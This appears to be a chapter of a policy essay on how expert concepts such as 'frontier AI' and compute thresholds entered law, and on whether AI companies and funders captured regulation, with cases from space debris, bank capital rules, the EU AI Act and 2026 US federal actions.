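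Within about a year, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI argued to much the same officials for both compute thresholds and risk thresholds for regulating AI. Governments adopted compute thresholds, which use a quantity that developers can calculate in advance, but have not adopted risk thresholds, which depend on guessing how many people will try to make a virus.

None of these conditions is strictly necessary, though. The US government made maximum sustainable yield its fishing policy when it already knew exactly what it wanted and before anyone had a tested way to calculate the yield. A concept can also succeed because it suits a powerful state.

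### Space debris

The UN's talks on debris in orbit are a useful check from outside arms control and environmental treaties. Machoň (2023) followed them from the late 1970s in *The Influence of Epistemic Communities on International Political Negotiations*. In 1978 the scientists Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais warned that each collision between satellites would scatter fragments and make further collisions more likely. The Czech astronomer Luboš Perek, then head of the UN's space office, raised the danger at the UN a year later.

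Experts on space debris cited both numbers and accidents, as the theory recommends. The numbers included a count of more than 7,100 objects in orbit in 1987, of which only about 5 per cent were working satellites. The accidents included the Soviet satellite that scattered radioactive material over Canada in 1978. Even so, debris did not become a regular agenda item for the UN's scientific subcommittee on space until 1994.

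By then the non-governmental scientific bodies had a programme to stop creating debris and to remove what was already there. In 2002 the subcommittee handed the technical work to a committee of national space agencies. The agencies kept the first aim but dropped removal, because they expected governments to reject it as expensive and a threat to military activity in space. The UN adopted non-binding guidelines on that basis in 2007.

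All five premises held reasonably well, but governments adopted only half of the programme. The argument evidently needs a sixth premise, that powerful governments can accept the burdens the programme would place on them.

The case also counts against Cross's idea that cohesive communities persuade best. Machoň scored the four bodies on her signs of professionalism. The three non-governmental bodies met all of his criteria, while the agencies' committee met one only partly, because it had no competitive or multi-stage selection of members. The agencies' version won anyway, and Machoň suggests that their official status helped. He acknowledges that documents from the talks cannot rule out other influences. He also relied partly on Perek, who had been a leading participant.

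### Federal policy in Washington, 2026

The Trump administration first discarded the experts' concepts, including the federal duty to report large training runs, but changed course in 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in early May that the Commerce Department would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and called this a sharp change from a policy of rapid innovation without guardrails.

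The department already had a body that could do this, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had been giving it models to test before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The institute also reports that the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier proposed that week that developers share models with significant new abilities a few weeks before release. This would need no new law. Ball had advised the White House on AI in 2025.

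Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency, the signals intelligence agency, would decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials also had to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing.

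The order's resemblance to Ball and Frazier's earlier proposal is weak evidence that they influenced it. According to a commentator quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an earlier draft of the order had leaked, and Trump had refused to sign it because it was too regulatory. In this account, the main change was a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30. The commentator thought the order was a mistake, but called it a win for officials concerned with safety over those who wanted to speed up AI. If this is right, a contest inside the administration decided the outcome, and outside experts may have only supplied arguments to one side.

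The order's vocabulary is easier to trace. "Frontier model" is a term used by companies and researchers, and Just Security, a law and policy site, dismissed it as "tech jargon" with a "sketchy origin story". The order's test is a capability threshold, a kind of test that researchers and companies developed together in 2023. But the threshold covers only cyberattacks, not biological weapons or loss of control, and the order drops training compute as a measure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. Security agencies see the problem this way, as Cross would have predicted.

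Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic without using any of these mechanisms. It barred foreigners from using the company's new model, Claude Fable 5, a step the Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called "chaotic". Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Conner.

Under American law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, this rule fits chatbots poorly, because the answers a foreigner might obtain do not exist yet and the Commerce Department has said that potential access does not count as release. A rule issued in the last days of Biden's presidency would have provided a better-suited category by controlling the parameters of closed models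 trained with at least 10^26 operations. Trump's officials rescinded it in May 2025.

The condition that a concept should fit existing law put the AI experts at a disadvantage here, because officials in a hurry used a power they already had, even though it was unrelated to frontier AI.

OpenAI felt similar pressure. On 26 June it confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the leading companies met officials at the White House in the first week of August, while smaller developers complained of being left out. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary scheme at about that time but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto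 Licensing System* (2026) calls the scheme voluntary "in name only".

Outsiders therefore cannot tell which models the scheme covers. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* recommends that any trigger, whether a published number or a secret test, be used only as a first screen. Heim and Koessler gave governments the same advice about compute in 2024, but critics now had to give it without knowing what the trigger was.

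On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. They promised controls to monitor their models' "capabilities and alignment", outside evaluations and a board committee to review progress, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the promises "morally binding", but officials announced no means of enforcing them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Londono (2026), writing more favourably for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, saw a path towards a standard for self-regulation, with some questions unanswered.

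The accord puts "alignment" in a document that the president endorsed. The White House also adopted the safety community's term "superintelligence" but changed its meaning. Bostrom used the word for an intellect far beyond any human's. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives the document's title as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. He also ordered federal agencies to use the term, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026), so in federal usage it can now cover AI systems as simple as a spam filter.

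The US government borrowed terms and a form of testing from AI researchers, but the NSA set the threshold and trade officials applied the only compulsion. Of the four levels of adoption, the researchers' concepts reached wording and, in a narrow and secret form, measurement, but not legal duty.

### Were the standards ready?

Joshua Achiam, a long-time OpenAI researcher, has accused AI safety researchers of having no standards ready for officials to use. If he is right, they did not meet the condition for influence that best fits the other cases.

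Several facts support his view. The June order directed the NSA to develop a test and a threshold, which would have been unnecessary if officials had trusted existing ones. Companies word their capability thresholds differently and can change them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that OpenAI, a frontier developer, offered a full framework while Washington was searching for an approach.

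The researchers can reply that officials discarded what was ready to use. The government had already adopted the reporting threshold and the export category when Trump took office. The Commerce Department's testing centre was still operating, but the order gave the decisive judgement to the NSA. Companies also had standards of a sort. Discussing SB 1047 after its veto, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that many developers had already agreed to test their models before release, though no law required it.

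OpenAI's framework is evidence against the charge. It would write the Californian, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, stop states from making their own rules, and strengthen the Commerce Department's testing centre. Those three laws use the researchers' threshold of 10^26 operations, and California's law also follows parts of a report by the state's expert group. OpenAI had this proposal ready partly because policy researchers and state legislators had already done much of the work.

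A narrower version of Achiam's charge is right. Researchers could tell officials which models to examine and how to test them, but they had not agreed on a pass mark, such as how much help with a cyberattack is too much. Technical work alone cannot set a pass mark, because the choice depends on how much risk the public should bear. Even if researchers had published a threshold, an administration that classified its own might have ignored it. California's legislators took up their experts' practical tests within months, but the governor had asked for the advice.

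### Objections to the conditions

Most studies of epistemic communities start with a successful agreement and then look for the experts behind it. This makes almost any common circumstance look like a cause. Suppose experts try to influence 100 decisions and succeed in 20, and officials were uncertain in 18 of those 20. A scholar who studies only the successes will find uncertainty in 90 per cent of them and list it as a condition for influence. But if officials were also uncertain in 72 of the 80 failures, the rate is the same, and uncertainty made no difference to whether the experts succeeded.

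Some scholars have studied cases where experts were absent or had little influence. Haas compared Mediterranean countries with and without ecologists in their ministries. In the journal issue that Haas introduced, M. J. Peterson studied whaling, where biologists had much less influence than the industry at first and environmental campaigners later. But Cross complains that most of the research consists of single cases, and Zito admitted choosing the EU's acid rain policy because it was an easy test. Cross's table is best read as a list of hypotheses, several of which nobody has tested on cases where experts failed to gain influence.

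Another objection is that governments choose advisers who already agree with them, so the advice changes nothing. In the debris talks, this selection limited the advice for about a decade but not permanently. The UN subcommittee replaced independent scientists with a committee of the governments' own space agencies, and the committee dropped the expensive proposal. After a working satellite and a dead one collided in 2009, however, the committee recommended that the UN discuss removing large pieces of debris, which was close to what the independent scientists had wanted. Delegates then began to argue about who would pay.

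Crises are the hardest cases for the theory. Haas expected them to lead officials to consult experts, but they can also reduce experts' influence. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites in a weapons test, increasing the amount of space debris by about a quarter. The test made the subject more important, and the space experts tried to use it to bring anti-satellite weapons into the talks. The UN's space committee replied that weapons were a matter for the Conference on Disarmament, a separate body, which took the subject out of the experts' control.

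Similarly, once officials in Washington regarded AI as a cybersecurity problem, the NSA had a better claim to set the threshold than researchers who had spent years studying biological weapons and loss of control. A crisis seems to increase the demand for expertise, and how officials classify the problem determines which experts they turn to.

Urgency can also make earlier advice look out of date. By the time of the September accord, a break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had added to the alarm, and OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over the break-in. When reporters asked Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, about legislation, he said that fast-moving technology and a lack of consensus had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of the House's task force on AI, which were less than two years old.

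## Capture

According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI published its framework for federal AI law in June 2026, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. Officials may have good reasons to use a proposal like this, but any resulting law will also apply to the company that wrote the proposal.

**Regulatory capture** occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or another narrow interest, instead of the public. In the classic account, published in 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that established firms often want regulation because a government can keep out their competitors. American railways, for instance, gained when states limited the weight lorries could carry. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss later described a second form, "corrosive" capture, in which an industry weakens the rules that apply to it.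 Critics accuse AI companies of both forms of capture.

In **cognitive capture**, officials come to see a problem as the regulated firms do, even though nobody has paid or pressured them to. The economist Willem Buiter applied the phrase to the US Federal Reserve in 2008 because he thought it had absorbed Wall Street's view. James Kwak, a legal scholar, suggested that officials are most likely to adopt an industry's outlook when they identify with its people, look up to them or meet them socially, and when the evidence is too complicated to settle the matter.

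### Banks that measured their own risk

The standard example is bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Under an international agreement of 1988, a bank needed $8 million of capital for a $100 million loan to a company, however risky the company was. In 1993 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the main economies, proposed a standard formula for the capital needed to cover trading losses as well. Banks objected that their own statistical models were more accurate, and from 1996 the committee let them use those models. In 2004 it extended this approach to loans.

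Each bank could now estimate the chance that a borrower would default within a year, and a formula turned the estimate into a capital requirement. For a typical $100 million company loan, a bank needed about $7.4 million of capital if its estimate was 1 per cent and about $4 million if it was 0.25 per cent. A bank that made its borrowers look safer could therefore lend more with the same capital.

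Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig found that German banks' borrowers defaulted more often than the banks' models predicted, by half a percentage point to a full point. The banks had charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the risk.

The banks had a real argument, though. The 1988 rule treated all companies alike, and a model that distinguished between them could have been an improvement. Supervisors also allowed for error by multiplying the banks' estimates of trading losses by at least three, and by more if actual losses exceeded the estimates too often. Models of loan losses were harder to check, because defaults are rare in good years and a faulty model can look right until a recession. In 2017 the committee limited how far the models could lower a bank's measured risk, which must now be at least 72.5 per cent of the figure the standard method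 gives.

Agreement between officials and an industry does not prove capture, because the industry may be right. Carpenter proposed that anyone who alleges capture should show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and that the industry's actions plausibly caused much of the move. This standard is demanding, and claims of cognitive capture rarely meet the last part, because cognitive capture can happen without anyone intending it.

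A practical test for capture is whether officials would have noticed if the industry had been wrong. Officials persuaded by evidence can usually name a result that would change their minds, and they have looked for it in data that the industry did not select. Captured officials check the industry using its own measure. Officials partly passed this test with trading models and largely failed it with loan models. The same test is relevant to California's AI law, because each company chooses the capability thresholds by which it judges its own models.

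### What 17 experts told Wei and colleagues

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues asked 17 experts on AI policy in the United States which outcomes would count as capture, and which companies were influencing policy and how. The experts worried mainly about three outcomes: no regulation, weak regulation, and regulation that favours some goals, such as national competitiveness, at the expense of others. They were thus more concerned about corrosive capture, in which industry weakens regulation, than about rules that keep out rivals.

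| Channel of influence | Experts who raised it, of 17 | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which problems officials take up |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies lobby and campaign for particular rules |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund or employ the researchers whom officials consult |
| Information management | 9 | Companies control what officials learn about their systems |
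| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Officials defer to people whose prestige impresses them |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies shape what journalists report |

The order of the table is more interesting than the exact counts. Agenda-setting, which leaves few records, ranked above lobbying, which the law makes at least partly visible. Because only 17 people were interviewed, and they were reporting impressions, the interviews show where to look for capture but not how much of it there was.

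Later work has done more to widen the search for capture than to test the claims about it. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, lists 27 mechanisms and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common categories were influence over how people talk about AI, and the evasion or contentious interpretation of existing laws. The count depends on what journalists chose to report, so it is weak evidence of which mechanisms change policy. Filippo Lancieri, Laura Edelson and Stefan Bechtold pointed to governments' own motives. Governments compete to host a successful AI industry, so a company can often get lenient rules by presenting itself as a national asset. Carmel Finley describes something similar in a history of maximum sustainable yield, a concept that suited American fishing fleets.

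### The charge that companies shape the terms

Staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped to write *Frontier AI Regulation*, and critics concluded that the industry had chosen the vocabulary for its own regulation. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, made this complaint about the Bletchley summit. Gina Helfrich, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, argued in a 2024 article that people should stop using "frontier AI". In her view, the word "frontier" recalls the settlement of the American West, where settlers took land where other people already lived, makes a commercial race sound like exploration, and draws attention to what comes next and away from the harm existing systems do.

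Helfrich's point about connotation holds regardless of who coined the phrase, but it is weak evidence of capture. Chinese officials were using "frontier AI" by 2018. Company employees were a minority of the paper's co-authors, and they signed proposals for registration and possibly licensing. Better evidence is that the British government replaced the researchers' clause about danger with wording close to that of the companies' own forum.

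In Europe, critics who allege capture can point to legal duties as well as words. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents that *Time* magazine published in 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

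The European Parliament voted in June 2023 to make the developers of all foundation models assess and reduce foreseeable risks. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. Two young companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, stood to gain. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was by then a Mistral adviser and shareholder. Negotiators reached a compromise in December.

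| Training compute | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Agreement, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | Assess and reduce risks, document the model and register it | Publish information about the model and follow a code of conduct | Document the model, respect copyright and summarise the training data |
| 5 × 10^25 | The same | The same | All of the above, and also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model |

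The duties narrowed, since a developer below 10^25 operations no longer had to reduce its model's risks. Whether industry captured the result depends on which companies one means. The three governments failed to remove the binding duties, and the heaviest ones fell on the largest developers, including OpenAI. Smaller European companies gained most. Policy researchers had also recommended that governments reserve strict rules for the most capable models, so the compromise suited both them and Mistral.

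The French position seems closer to industrial policy than to bribery or deception. Ministers openly wanted a European competitor to the American companies. Yet the argument for lenient rules came partly from a former minister with shares in a company that would benefit. In February 2024, two months after the agreement, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which had also invested in the company. Several members of the Parliament felt that officials had misled them about Mistral's independence.

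### The charge that a few funders shape the research

Philanthropists pay for much of the research on AI safety that officials read. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2019 it gave $55 million to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which advises Washington on AI. It has also been a major funder of the Centre for the Governance of AI, whose researchers led the work on frontier AI and compute thresholds.

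Some of Open Philanthropy's money pays for people inside government. *Politico* reported in October 2023 that the funder had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies and pays their salaries. In December it reported that the RAND Corporation had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and had played a key part in preparing President Biden's executive order on AI. The December report is the best lead on who advised the order's drafters, but it does not establish who chose the threshold of 10^26 operations.

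The funders had financial and personal ties to the companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI for years and later joined Anthropic, is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy disclosed the couple's engagement in 2017, when it made a grant to OpenAI, where Amodei's brother Dario then worked.

A funder can influence policy without changing any researcher's views. Suppose 100 qualified researchers want to advise the government, and 50 of them worry mainly about future catastrophes and 50 about present discrimination. If a funder pays for 30 of the first group and only three of the second get funding, officials will meet ten advisers of the first kind for each one of the second. Even if all 33 are sincere, officials will get a distorted idea of what experts think. Philanthropic money could produce cognitive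 capture in this way.

Horizon replied that it does not tell its fellows which policies to support. Defenders of the funders add that almost nobody else was paying for this research, and that a foundation, unlike a company, earns nothing from a licensing rule. Grantees also criticise the companies. Transformer, whose main funder finances much of the field, published one of the harshest attacks on Anthropic's draft bill in October 2026.

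These replies answer the accusation that funders buy conclusions. They are weaker against the problem of selection, because the 30 researchers can disagree about everything else and still agree on which problem comes first. It is also easier to show that the money brought access than that it produced policy results. The Trump administration revoked Biden's order and dropped training compute from its own order of June 2026, so the funders' network did not keep its influence over federal policy.

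### The charge that safety rules protect the leading firms

David Sacks, a venture investor who advised President Trump on AI, has accused Anthropic for some time of using fear of AI to obtain rules that only a large company can afford to follow. In August 2026 he said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that license drivers and are notorious for their queues. Amodei replied that the company tries to design rules that slow down the leading developers and help smaller competitors, for example by exempting companies with low revenue (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*).

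On 16 October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Sacks wrote the next day that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objected to the bill's threshold of 10^25 training operations. On 30 November he raised the threshold again and put the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times higher, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

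The economics behind the charge are sound. Suppose testing, reports and outside evaluators cost a company $10 million a year. That would be 20 per cent of revenue for a start-up with sales of $50 million, but about 0.015 per cent for Anthropic, whose annualised revenue was $65 billion in August. A low compute threshold alone would also cover quite small firms, since Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for 10^25 operations costs only about $7 million.

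The framework behind the bill, which Anthropic (2026) proposed in June, also has a financial condition. It would cover a developer only if it exceeds 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The start-up in the example would be exempt. Sacks is right if legislators drop the financial condition, but if they keep it, his prediction fails for nearly every start-up. A company that had just reached $500 million would still spend a share of its revenue 130 times larger than Anthropic's. Sacks also has a stake in the outcome, because his firm invests in start-ups.

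Safety advocates, by contrast, attacked the same bill as too weak and compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

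To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to prove its case to a federal judge. The judge would also have to weigh the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, its users and the public (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored California's law, pointed out that the draft did not mention the harm of leaving a dangerous model on the market.

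The draft was also weaker than what Anthropic had recommended in public four months earlier.

| Question | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the outside evaluators? | Government standards, and possibly licences | The evaluators certify themselves |
| Who pays them? | Government or a common fund, so that no developer controls their income | The developer may pay, if the fee does not depend on the result |
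| Who can stop a dangerous model? | Several options, including direct action by an agency | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it |
| When does federal law override state law? | Only if the federal rules are at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | At once, for disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports |
| Who can update the rules? | An agency, after yearly reviews | Mostly Congress, by passing another law |

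The framework had warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies pick the evaluator that will ask the least of them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted this from the draft, expecting auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints, with objections, a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino described the draft as a translation of the framework for a few congressional offices. He said the company would rewrite the part on state law, the figures of $1 billion and 50 people came from California, and courts should guard against abuse of the power to stop a model. In December, Amodei said he had not read the text and his staff had gone beyond their task, according to EconoTimes'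 *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

Cimino's worry about abuse is reasonable, since the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June with little explanation. But a company that has just been harmed by a government power is a poor choice to write the limits on it. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thought Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a government unable to enforce rules against anyone. Judging by the bill's published terms, the charge of corrosive capture is stronger than Sacks's charge that the bill would shut out competitors. Any capture was only attempted, since the backlash came before any member of Congress had introduced the bill.

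Earle (2026) reports in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that Anthropic also gave $40 million to Public First Action, a political committee that favours AI regulation. Leading the Future, a rival committee with links to OpenAI, helped to defeat a candidate whom Anthropic's allies had supported in a New York primary. Because both sides are spending, neither company can easily set the terms of the argument alone, but people without tens of millions of dollars have less chance of being heard.

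A rule can also benefit a company and still be a good rule. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the laws brought them customers. Opponents of AI regulation often use this story to discredit such regulation. But DuPont expected to profit from a ban on CFCs, and CFCs still endangered the ozone layer. Kahn makes a similar point about restaurants. Hygiene rules probably favour the big chains, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and customers are better off with the rules.

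### Officials need people who know the systems

The best defence of company influence is that nobody else knows enough about the technology. Developers know how they trained a model, what it did in tests and which safeguards users have already broken. A government that refused to talk to them would write worse rules, and one that refused to hire anyone with industry experience would struggle to find staff. Carpenter and Moss add that some influence may be worth accepting, because a partly captured regulator can still do more good than no regulator.

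This argument strongly supports consulting companies but only weakly supports relying on them alone. Part of the usual reply is to disclose who paid for a study, who drafted a clause and who met the minister. The first page of the frontier AI paper listed its authors' employers, so readers could at least allow for the employers' interests. Readers cannot do the same with a draft bill that circulates privately.

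Officials also need advice from competing sources, because disclosure does not help an official who has nobody else to ask. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed in 1991 that governments give a public-interest group the same information the regulator has, a seat in negotiations and the right to sue. Wei and colleagues similarly recommended more technical staff in government and civil society, and funding for AI research that does not come from the industry. The bank regulators' floor of 72.5 per cent follows the same principle, since supervisors still use the banks' models but also keep a cruder measure that the banks do not control.

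### Four tests, applied to "frontier AI"

Four questions can help a reader check an expert term in a law for signs of capture. None of the answers proves capture, but a term that does badly on all four deserves suspicion.

The leading companies gain prestige from the term "frontier AI", which implies to customers that their models are the best. But the state laws impose duties on these companies and exempt developers that train models with fewer than 10^26 operations, the reverse of what Stigler's theory predicts.

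The term "frontier AI" at first exempted current products. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in July 2023 that existing models did not appear dangerous enough to qualify, and a year later no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations. The Bletchley definition covered products already on sale but imposed no duties on them. By late 2026 leading models were at around 10^27 operations, so they were no longer exempt, even though the law had not changed. If industry had designed the term to protect its products, the exemption would probably have lasted longer.

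Just before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions and digital rights groups, signed an open letter complaining that the people most affected by AI had little part in the summit and that its agenda put speculative dangers ahead of present ones. The signatories had no say over the definition of "frontier AI", which included the companies' wording nearly intact.

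**Do the authors accept versions that burden them?** The researchers among the authors supported registration and possibly licensing, which would have burdened their industry colleagues more than themselves. The companies' record is mixed. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which used the same threshold of 10^26 operations but would have forbidden dangerous releases. Anthropic asked for amendments to that bill and then cautiously favoured it, and Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 before the governor signed it. But SB 53 mostly made companies publish and follow policies like those they already had. The power to stop a model was a harder case, and Anthropic's own draft in October 2026 would have made that power difficult to use.
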